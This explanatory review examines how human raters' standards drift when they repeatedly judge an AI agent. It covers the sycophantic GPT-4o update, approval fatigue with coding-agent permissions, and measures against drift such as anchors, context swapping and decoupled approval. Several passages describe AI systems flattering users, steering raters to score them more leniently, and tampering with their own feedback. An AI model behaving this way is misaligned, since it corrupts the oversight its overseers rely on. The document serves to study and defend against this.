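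The repeated idea's score rose by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Participants weighted originality, clarity and other qualities about the same as before, so any change was in how generously they scored. The retuned evaluator matched the first-wave ratings more closely, but the apparent improvement in the ideas it chose disappeared once Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the change in the repeated idea's score.

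The paper's title overstates this result, because the interval includes zero and the average standard may not have moved. Correcting for such an uncertain change also makes a real improvement harder to detect, as does the overlap between the two sets of AI ideas, which shared 2.78 of their six ideas on average. The study does show that a team could easily mistake more generous raters for a better system. It can't show that the AI ideas caused any change in generosity, since participants had also become familiar with the scales and had three weeks to read other things.

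### People who learn an AI's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that an AI can change people's own judgements. In its main experiment, 50 people saw each array of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

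Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new arrays as "more sad". The exaggeration came from noise in the answers. When they trained the network on correct labels with a 3% tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the 3% tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it classified every array as sad, because the tilt was the only pattern it could learn. An approval model fitted to inconsistent ratings could similarly exaggerate a small shift that the raters share.

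A new group of 50 people first judged arrays on their own and showed no overall bias. Then, in each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Glickman and Sharot focused mainly on the initial answers, which participants gave before seeing the network's answer for that array. Over six blocks of trials, the share of "more sad" among these initial answers rose from 50.7% to 61.4%. By the end, participants had moved about three-quarters of the way from their starting point to the network's rate.

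In the human-only comparison, a second group of people took the network's place and learned from the first group's answers. A third group then saw the second group's answers. In two more conditions, participants were told either that the network was a person or that the people were an AI.

| Source of the other answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in initial answers |
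|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | Rose from 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | Rose from 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | Rose from 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | No reliable change (average 51.5%) |

Both the network's more biased answers and the AI label increased the effect. The people in the middle of the human-only chain had chosen "more sad" only 55% of the time, so they had less bias to pass on. The human-only result therefore doesn't rule out that people can pass on a bias.

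In a second experiment, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points. A group that worked only with this algorithm became biased by about 5 points. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so the same kind of learning can also improve a standard. In the main version of this experiment, participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. Asking raters whether an agent has changed them may therefore reveal little.

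The effect extended to a social judgement. One hundred people judged which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 38% afterwards. A control group that looked at fractals showed no such rise.

These experiments show that human answers can change a model and that a model can change people. But Glickman and Sharot used new people at each stage and never retrained the network on answers from the people it had biased, so they didn't test the full feedback loop. Their participants also weren't scoring the AI's work. The nearest equivalent in code review would be a note from the agent claiming that its own patch is good. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the learned bias lasts.

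### Weeks with the same chatbot

Research on recommender systems raised the question of lasting change earlier, mostly with simulated users. In 2022, Micah Carroll and colleagues argued in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a recommender trained over a long horizon has a direct incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. A myopic recommender lacks this incentive, but its recommendations can still change people. In their simulations, penalizing departures from the way users would have changed anyway prevented manipulative behaviour while keeping users engaged. But simulated users change only according to the rules researchers give them. Trials from 2025 and 2026 followed real people, but they used chatbots instead of recommenders and did not train the chatbots on participants' ratings.

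*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one language model, Llama-3.1-70B, by altering its internal activations. The versions ranged from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", and the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. Each participant used the same version throughout and rated it after every session on scales from 0 to 100.

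In the first session of a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated relationship-seeking versions of an AI about 11 points more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session, and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. The researchers assigned the versions at random and never retrained them, so the change must have come from the participants or from what they chose to talk about. Some versions could remember earlier conversations, but this made no difference to the ratings. The pattern fits the idea that participants rated each version against what they had come to expect from it, so warmth raised ratings less over time and coldness lowered them less.

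This is fairly direct evidence that repeated use changes people's feedback, and the direction of the change is partly reassuring. In the earlier example of choosing between checkpoints, a month of ratings favoured the checkpoint that had made its raters more lenient. Here, a month of ratings would reduce the advantage of a chatbot that tries to be liked. The difference in perceived helpfulness between warm and cold versions did not reliably change, which is also encouraging for raters who judge usefulness. However, helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points a session relative to those for political ones.

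Participants' enjoyment of the chatbot and their attachment to it changed differently. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week, mostly because of the final week, when they were about to lose access. Their feeling that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found the opposite for how understood participants felt. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Participants in the sycophantic and neutral groups felt increasingly understood, with a steeper rise in the sycophantic group, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. Participants' other ratings after each session stayed flat or fell slightly.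 The two trials used different questions and chatbots, so it isn't clear which result would apply to another system.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They suggest that effortless agreement leads people to expect more of others. Such a change would worry a company whose raters also review colleagues' code, because a rater used to an agent's polished notes might mark down a colleague's terse but correct one. The difference in satisfaction was small, though, and the measure was exploratory.

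Smaller studies also differ in their findings. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews a three-week study in which people's social attraction to a chatbot fell, and a five-week study in which active users became more attached but not more dependent. Attraction, attachment, feeling understood and perceived helpfulness can evidently change in different directions, so none of them can serve as a measure of a rater's standard.

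Giving feedback may change the person who gives it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which people who corrected a system on questions with a right answer came to trust it less and think it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response. Feedback on matters of opinion had no such effect. If this applies to code review, the ten raters could become stricter about bugs just from pointing them out for three months.

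### Approving a coding agent's commands

Field data on coding agents are closer to the company's situation. When Anthropic collected these data, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic began to make an automatic checker the default instead. The data bear on how people change but not on how those changes affect a model, because a permission isn't a reward and Anthropic doesn't describe training on these decisions.

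Users become more permissive with experience. In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share is above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarizes the same study. The site also reports that experienced users interrupt the agent more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for newer users.

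More interruptions suggest that experienced users haven't simply stopped watching. They may have moved from checking every action to stepping in when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, describes trust building steadily but adds that some users may be changing the default settings to suit a preference for independence. Selection is also a problem, because people who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions. The average can therefore rise with experience even if no individual changes.

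A user's trust in an agent is justified if the agent has become reliable and the user would still stop a bad action. A user whose attention has dropped would let the bad action through. The approval rate barely distinguishes these two cases. If one command in fifty is dangerous, a user who rejects only the dangerous ones approves 98% of commands, and a user who reads nothing approves 100%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%, which could reflect careful reading, reflexive clicking or a mixture.

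Telling them apart requires inserting an action that a careful person would reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. During each session, Anthropic changed the displayed text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

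This is good evidence of inattention, since anyone who read and understood the command should have refused it, however reliable the agent had been until then. It is weaker evidence that attention declined. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been answering fastest from the start. More than four-fifths of testers missed the command even early on, so most of the misses can't have been caused by a long session. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and Anthropic published the figures to promote its automatic checker, which caught 89% of the same commands.

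Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the decline "approval fatigue". If it is fatigue, a break might reverse it, but the test covered only single sessions, so it can't show whether this happens. The effect might also depend on how Anthropic asks for approval. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans probably need changing more often than commands do, but people may also read more carefully when a request requires judgement than when it only interrupts their work.

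### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of user feedback making a widely used model worse is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days of releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

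OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. This is evidence that feedback changed the model, though OpenAI didn't isolate the ratings' effect from the other changes' effects.

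User approval also affected OpenAI's decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. Its small trials with users went well, and it gave those results more weight than the testers' concerns. This resembles the company's choice between checkpoints.

In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The failure didn't require users' standards to drift, though the statement might suggest that they had. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% said they would most want to continue with the sycophantic one. If ChatGPT's users were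 similar, their ratings could have favoured flattery from the first day, and one-step training would have taught the model to flatter them.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so many people must have used several versions of the model, and some must have rated more than one. This makes ChatGPT a natural place to look for drift in users' standards, but thumbs-up ratings from April 2025 and the previous summer applied to different answers from different versions. OpenAI's account does not compare how the same people would have rated the same answer at both times.

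## Measuring whether raters' standards have moved

Suppose the ten raters approved 62% of the agent's patches in the first week and 70% in the twelfth. The agent may have improved, the bug reports may have become easier, or the raters may have become more lenient. Changes like these can also offset each other, so a flat approval rate doesn't show that the raters' standards have stayed the same.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found such a case on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed language models, and vote for the better one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The share of "both are bad" votes rose only slightly, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Among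 pairs of models that had stayed the same, the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, so voters had become harder to satisfy as the models improved.

Agreement between raters doesn't show whether their standards have moved, either. If all ten raters add a point to every score, they agree as closely as before and rank the patches in the same order. On Chatbot Arena, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often in August 2024 as in January, but the share of voters who rejected both answers rose by about 14 percentage points for the same pairs of models.

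### Rating the same item again

The simplest check is to have raters score something that hasn't changed. A *hidden repeat* is an item the rater has already scored, mixed in with new work without the rater being told. An *anchor item* is a fixed example with a known earlier score, possibly from someone else. If the score of either kind of item changes, a better agent or easier tasks can't be the reason.

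*Who Drifted* (2026) describes this method for language models that judge another system's outputs. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside human-labeled items, called anchors. At regular intervals, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor. An update to the system changes only the ordinary items, while a change in the judge affects the scores of both ordinary items and anchors. The method is harder to use with human judges because they may remember the anchors.

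Repeated items also detect only changes that occur between the two ratings. In Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, two researchers judged whether 1,000 uses of "rather than" in scientific papers were annoying or legitimate, working in two batches on different days. Within each batch, 40 early items reappeared later in disguise. One annotator gave the same label on 61 of the 80 repeats and the other on 67, and few of the changes were to or from "annoying". Yet the second annotator found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The first annotator's rate hardly changed (11.5% and 11.6%), although that annotator thought they were growing more annoyed.

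No item was repeated across the two batches, so the repeats couldn't have detected a jump between them. Forty repeats would have been too few anyway, since a rise of 4.4 points changes only about two labels in 40. The jump may also be partly due to chance, because the batches contained different items and the annotator's trend over the whole labelling order wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). To be useful to the company, repeats would have to span weeks and number in the hundreds.

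A rater can be consistent in one respect and change in another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. A code reviewer might similarly keep finding the same bugs but penalize them less. It therefore helps to record which faults a rater noticed separately from the score they gave.

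Anchors with an obvious fault can also reveal inattention, provided they appear throughout the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a person labelling 200 images whose accuracy was almost perfect for the first 120 or so and then fell sharply. Checking only among the first 100 images would have missed this.

Educational testers call the rescoring of old answers *trend scoring*, and Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that the choice of anchor answers alone can make raters look stricter or more lenient. Suppose the company picks only patches that scored 9 in the first week. Some of them deserved an 8 and got a 9 by luck, so the average will fall on rescoring even if the raters' standards haven't moved. To avoid this, the company can score the patches a second time in the first week and compare later scores with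 that second score, separately for each original score. Neither score in that comparison was used to select the patches, so a lucky first score doesn't bias it.

Raters may recognize an anchor and repeat their old score from memory, which hides drift. To avoid this, the company could save 100 first-week patches and split them at random for each rater. The rater would score 50 immediately and the other 50 in the twelfth week, so they would never see the same patch twice. The comparison is noisier because the two halves contain different patches, but a difference in scores too large to be due to chance would still show that scoring had changed.

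Anchors also become outdated. A patch that relied on a popular library in the first week may deserve a lower score once the library's developers have abandoned it. First-week patches also can't show how raters treat habits the agent developed later. The company can add newer anchors every month, as long as raters score the old and new sets side by side for a while before the company drops the old ones.

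Chen and colleagues used a looser anchor, keeping the models fixed but using new prompts. In the 14 model pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. To test whether fixed models could correct for the drift, they took each of 18 models, estimated the monthly shift from pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted that shift from the model's own results. The average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The company could do something similar by running its first-week agent on a few current bug reports. Raters couldn't recognize the patches, but harder bug reports could make raters seem stricter even if their standards hadn't changed.

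### Estimating each rater's severity

Educational testers have long had to separate the quality of an essay from the severity of the person marking it. Their usual tool is the *many-facet Rasch model*. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, starts from a version in which each rater's severity can change over time:

$$P_{jrtk}=\frac{\exp\sum_{m=1}^{k}D(\theta_j-\beta_{rt}-d_m)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp\sum_{m=1}^{l}D(\theta_j-\beta_{rt}-d_m)}$$

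Here $P_{jrtk}$ is the probability that rater $r$ gives the work of student $j$ the score $k$ at time $t$, on a scale from 1 to $K$. The student's ability is $\theta_j$, which for the company would be the quality of a patch. The rater-by-time term $\beta_{rt}$ is the severity of rater $r$ at time $t$, and $d_m$ is the difficulty of getting from score $m-1$ to score $m$. $D$ is a scaling constant of 1.7, and $m$ and $l$ index the scores. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

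The model is easier to read as the odds between two neighbouring scores:

$$\ln\frac{P_{jrtk}}{P_{jrt,k-1}}=D(\theta_j-\beta_{rt}-d_k)$$

A more severe rater is less likely to give the higher of any two adjacent scores on the scale. If raters only approve or reject, a drop in severity of about 0.21 raises a patch's chance of approval from 62% to 70%.

Estimating a separate severity for every rater and day takes a lot of data. Uto's extension uses the fact that a rater's severity today is usually close to yesterday's:

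$$\beta_{rt}\sim N(\beta_{r,t-1},\,\sigma_r)$$

The extension draws each rater's severity at each time from a normal distribution centred on its previous value, and $\sigma_r$ measures how much rater $r$ tends to drift. In simulations, the extension reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.244 to 0.165 when every rater scored every essay, and from 0.401 to 0.277 when only two raters scored each essay. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the simulated raters drifted exactly as the extension assumes.

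Uto also collected real scores from ten raters, who each marked 134 essays by Japanese university students over four days, a quarter each day in random order. Five more raters followed instructions to mark in a biased way. One became stricter each day, one became more lenient, one alternated, and the other two stuck mainly to certain scores. These five make a good test because the analyst knows what each was trying to do. Uto reports that the extension also worked on the real data.

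A rater's standard includes more than severity, as the two raters who stuck to certain scores show. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (2001) also covers raters who come to use the extremes of the scale more or less often. A rater who stops giving 1s and 10s can keep the same average, so *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (2007) used benchmark essays to examine exam readers' severity, accuracy and use of the scale separately.

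Without further information, the model can't be used to distinguish a better agent from more lenient raters, because quality and severity enter it only through the difference $\theta_j-\beta_{rt}$. If every patch in the twelfth week were one unit better and every rater one unit stricter, all the probabilities would stay the same. This problem doesn't arise with Uto's essays because the random order gave each day's essays about the same average quality. The company can't shuffle its patches across the three months, so it needs anchors in every period to make the weeks comparable.

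Without anchors, the model can still detect a rater who has drifted away from the others, if work is assigned to the raters at random. In *Essays.txt*, a page from the manual for a Rasch analysis program, Linacre shows how to look for such drift among 12 essay readers over eight sessions. The analysis fixes the overall effect of every session at zero and looks for readers whose severity was unusual in a particular session. If all the readers had drifted together and each session had its own students, the drift would look like a change in the students.

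### Raters who have never seen the agent

In the twelfth week, the company could also recruit a panel of programmers who had never seen the agent's work and have them score the same patches as the ten regular raters. If the panel approves 62% of the patches and the regulars approve 70%, the quality of the patches can't explain the gap. But the regulars might have been more generous from the start, so the company would need a similar panel in the first week to show how much of the gap is new.

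The panel's standard may be wrong. Raters who have spent three months with the agent may have learned that a certain kind of test hides bugs, so they reject patches that newcomers approve. On the approval rate alone, this looks the same as raters becoming too strict. Patches with known bugs can help tell the two apart. If the experienced raters catch more of the bugs than newcomers do and approve just as many sound patches, they have become more skilled.

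Newcomers' standards can move too. For the same pair of models on Chatbot Arena, people casting their first recorded vote were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later they arrived. Among voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month, though they followed network addresses, which don't always correspond to one person. Comparing regular voters with newcomers would therefore have missed roughly two-thirds of the change. Programmers who have never used the company's agent have probably used others, and their expectations may have risen in the same way.

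### Random assignment to an old version

Anchors can show that raters have changed, but not why. A panel doesn't solve this, because its members differ from the regular raters in everything that comes with three months on the job, including practice and boredom. To measure the agent's influence, the company has to randomly assign raters to different agents.

A study could recruit new raters and randomly assign each one to work with either the current agent or an unchanged copy of the first-week version. Both groups would work on the same bug reports with the same scoring guide for twelve weeks. Everyone would then score the same set of saved patches, written by both versions and by human programmers, with authorship hidden. Practice, tiredness and news about AI would affect both groups equally, on average. If the two groups' scores differed by more than chance would explain, the difference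 would be due to the version they had worked with.

The shared set matters because the groups' everyday scores are for different work. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of a chatbot, but each participant rated only their own version, so the trial didn't compare the groups' standards on the same answers. Scoring the shared set again after a few weeks' break would show whether any difference lasts.

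This experiment measures the current agent's influence relative to the old version's. If both versions write long functions, both groups may get used to them, and the comparison won't detect the change. A third group that reviews only human code would help detect it. The result also applies only to one particular agent. If the current agent keeps learning from its group's ratings, another training run might move its raters in a different direction.

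Chatbot Arena chooses which models a visitor sees, which creates a very small experiment of this kind. Chen and colleagues checked whether people judged more harshly just after seeing a strong model. When the previous model was 100 rating points stronger, the chance of a "both are bad" vote changed by −0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. This gives no sign that a single encounter makes people stricter. The effect of months of exposure is harder to isolate in these data because the models' average quality rose almost in step with calendar time. Chen and colleagues suggest giving people stronger or weaker AI on matched tasks, then having them all rate the same saved answers, with a delayed follow-up.

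### How many raters an experiment needs

Suppose the company wants to be able to detect a difference between 70% approval in one group and 62% in the other. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one if it is real (80% *power*). If every rating were independent, each group would need

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70\times0.30+0.62\times0.38)}{(0.70-0.62)^2}\approx 546$$

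ratings. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power.

Ratings by the same person aren't independent, because some people are more generous than others. If each person gives $m$ ratings and any two of those ratings have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of ratings is multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 20 ratings per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 1,065 ratings.

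| Ratings per person | Equivalent independent ratings per person | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 546 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 54 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 33 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 28 |

Extra ratings from the same people soon stop helping. If the company split ten raters into two groups of five, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more, such as 80% versus 62%, even with unlimited ratings.

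Measuring everyone before the experiment reduces the number of people it needs. If each person rates 100 patches before and 100 after, the company can compare how much people changed, so lasting differences in how generous they are don't affect the comparison. About 11 people per group would then be enough if everyone in a group changed by the same amount. People would probably drift by different amounts, which would raise the number.

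The company could check whether its ten regular raters' standards have moved without hiring anyone. Suppose each rater rescores 100 of the patches they scored in their first week, and about a fifth of the decisions to approve or reject change, as with the labels in Zamaraeva and colleagues' repeats. The 1,000 repeats would measure the net change in approval with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a shift of eight points would be obvious. To learn whether the agent had caused the shift, the company would probably have to hire more people.

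## Rotating and replacing raters

Rater rotation means moving raters between agents, versions or tasks so that no rater follows one agent for long. It might stop an agent from receiving higher scores because it has influenced a rater, and it might limit how far any one rater's standard moves. A schedule can do one without doing the other.

In the earlier choice between checkpoints A and B, B led by almost half a point over 20 days only because its notes had made its own five raters more generous. If the two groups of raters instead swap checkpoints every morning, each group spends every other day with B, so both groups grow more generous and both checkpoints benefit. A's average over the 20 days becomes 6.25 and B's about 6.23. A is slightly ahead because, from the second day on, its raters have always spent the previous day with B.

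The swap removes B's advantage without making the raters any less generous overall. All ten end the month half a point more generous, whereas without the swap five would end it about a point more generous and the other five wouldn't change.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* to hide the incentives that their outer loops revealed. It requires $N$ learners training in parallel and $N$ identical or similar environments.

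1. At each step, a fixed rule assigns every learner to a different copy. One such rule puts learner $i$ in copy $(i+t) \bmod N$ at step $t$.
2. Each learner observes its copy, acts and receives a reward.
3. Every learner moves on to another copy, while each copy keeps whatever changes the last learner made to it.
4. After $T$ steps, the outer loop compares the learners as before and copies the best over the worst.

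If $N$ is greater than $T$, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop makes its next comparison.

The prisoner's dilemma test shows why this works. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. Suppose one learner out of ten always cooperates and the other nine always defect. Without swapping, the cooperator receives the extra 1 itself, and the outer loop copies that learner. With swapping, the extra 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next. The cooperator always arrives after a defector and earns $-1$, the learner that follows it earns 1/2, and the other eight earn $-1/2$. The cooperator then has the lowest reward, so the outer loop overwrites it.

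In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly the level seen in learners with no outer loop. It also worked for Q-learning, where no agent learned to cooperate more than half the time. With swapping, a different learner took the previous action, which removes most of the correlation that had misled the earlier agents.

The exception was that with only ten learners and a comparison after every step, learners still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that the outer loop soon fills a small population with copies of a few learners, so a cooperator is more likely to follow its own duplicate and receive the benefit.

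This problem is worse if the company trains only one agent. Moving raters between identical copies of that agent changes nothing, because every rater's previous note still came from the same policy. Swapping raters helps when the company compares agents that differ, for example in checkpoint or prompt, but only if it compares them over the same weeks. Otherwise, a later version would be rated by people whom an earlier version had already made more lenient.

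### Why swapping failed in the news simulation

Context swapping did not reduce drift in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. There were 20 recommenders and a comparison every ten steps, so no recommender returned to an audience between comparisons. When combined with the outer loop, swapping had no clear effect on how fast or how far users drifted. Without the outer loop, swapping mainly made the recommenders learn less well.

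Their own explanation is that the copies diverge. All 20 start with the same users, but each changes as recommenders act in it, so the best prediction in one copy may be wrong in another. A recommender that moves between copies at every step has to serve 20 different audiences. This accounts well for the poorer learning but less well for the drift, because it doesn't explain why recommenders kept changing each audience just as fast when they could no longer benefit from doing so.

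Another possible explanation, which they don't offer, is that all the recommenders push users the same way. Under the simulation's rules, an article has the same effect on a user whichever recommender shows it. Twenty recommenders taking turns would therefore narrow an audience about as fast as one would. But this explains only the drift that happens without the outer loop. The outer loop added more drift, and swapping should have removed that extra drift if it came from recommenders investing in their own audiences. The recommenders also can't all have been pushing towards the same users and topics, because the copies would then have stayed alike.

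A third possible explanation, also not from the paper, is that narrowing the audience did not lower the recommenders' immediate reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the current reward, so one-step training removes it once swapping has taken away the later benefit. In the news simulation, the article that best matches a user's interests may be both the most accurate prediction now and the quickest way to narrow the audience. Training would then favour it with or without a later benefit. Adding a small immediate penalty for narrowing the audience would test this explanation, and regularly resetting all the copies to a common audience would test the one about divergence. The published experiments include neither test.

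Both of these problems could affect human raters. A security specialist and a web developer want different things from a patch, so an agent that moves between them gets less consistent guidance. And if every checkpoint writes confident notes because raters like them today, swapping checkpoints won't stop raters from getting used to confident notes. In the rater model, each rater would still settle 2.0 units from their starting point. At best, swapping would remove the extra 0.8 units that came from steering.

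### Rating an action the agent did not take

A second way to separate an agent from the benefits of its influence is to change which action the rater scores. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent independently draw two actions from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one, and the rater scores the other, called the *query*. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to its score. As in MONA, later scores don't count.

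Suppose a plain note deserves a 6 and a soothing note a 5, but whenever the agent sends a soothing note, the rater adds 2 points to whatever they score at that step. If the rater scores the note that was sent, the soothing note gets a 7 and scores higher than the plain one. With decoupling, sending soothing notes raises the scores of both kinds of query. If the agent sends them half the time, plain queries average 7 and soothing ones 6, so the plain note scores higher.

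The general argument needs the influence to be *additive* and *query-independent*, meaning that it adds the same amount $u$ to the score of every possible query. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the uninfluenced approval of query $k$ in state $s$, the average update to the policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+u)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[u]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

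The two factors in the last term separate because the agent draws the query independently of the action it carries out. The final factor is zero because the probabilities of all the queries must add up to one, so any increases are offset by decreases. The influence therefore averages to zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can tamper with it by moving the blocks. A pre-trained network supplied the approval, so no human rater was involved.

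| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| One-step approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Comparison agent with feedback it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

One-step training alone prevented most of the tampering. Agents trained this way moved blocks they came across while collecting apples but did not go looking for them. Decoupling prevented much of the rest. The comparison agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. These rates are averages of only two training runs per method, though Uesato and colleagues report that they varied little between runs, except under ordinary training.

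Decoupling cancels only some of the changes that can occur in a rater with a memory. If weeks of soothing notes have made a rater add a point to every score, the extra point cancels out of the updates. But if they have made the rater prefer soothing notes to plain ones, the influence depends on the query and doesn't cancel. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which they call *self-aggrandizing actions*: actions that raise the score of queries about the same action. They consider their assumption too strong for many real settings, but suspect that decoupling could still help if such actions were rare enough.

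In the rater model, drift changes which note the rater likes best, so decoupling leaves the displacement at 2.0. If the same rater reads both the note the agent sends and the note they score, and each moves their expectations equally, the displacement doubles to 4.0. Decoupling also can't stop a persuasive note from raising its own score, because the rater has to read the note to score it.

It also makes the rater's job harder. Uesato and colleagues point out that the supervisor has to imagine what would have followed from an action that never happened. This may add less work for raters under MONA, who already have to predict consequences without seeing them, but they would spend their time on patches that nobody applies.

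### Sharing the notes among more raters

To limit drift itself, a company has to reduce each rater's exposure or give raters time to recover. In the original rater model, one person reads every note. Suppose ten people now take turns with the same notes, and each recovers at the same pace as before while the others are rating. Each note a rater reads still moves them by $\alpha b=0.01$, but the backward pull now acts ten times for each note. The displacement settles at

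$$m=\frac{\alpha b}{10\rho}=0.2$$

instead of 2.0.

This depends on raters recovering between ratings. If they don't ($\rho=0$), sharing the notes among raters only slows the drift. After 1,000 notes, a single rater would have moved 10 units, while each of ten raters would have moved 1. After 10,000 notes, each of the ten would have moved 10 units and would still be drifting.

Each of the company's ten raters already scores eighty actions a day, so to get this benefit it would need a hundred raters for the same number of ratings, or it would have to collect a tenth as many. It could also have its raters spend nine-tenths of their time on other work, but that would help only if the other work didn't contain the same kind of notes. If the raters used the agent for their own programming and read as many notes there as a rater does in the original model, they would settle at 2.0 again.

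### Replacing raters after a fixed number of ratings

Replacement can hold the standard in place even if people never recover. Suppose each rater leaves after 50 ratings and a newcomer with the original expectations takes over. The company staggers the starting dates, so the group always contains both new and experienced raters. The agent can't tell who will read a note, so it writes for the group's average expectation $M$, at $M+b$. With no recovery and a limit of $K$ ratings per person, the average settles at

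$$M=b\left(\frac{\alpha K}{1-(1-\alpha)^K}-1\right)$$

For $K=50$ this is about 0.29. If everyone left at once instead, expectations would climb to 0.5 and then drop back to zero, and the agent would have to adapt to the new group each time.

One of the company's raters would reach a limit of 50 ratings in less than a day. The company needs 50,000 ratings in three months, so it would have to find a thousand people.

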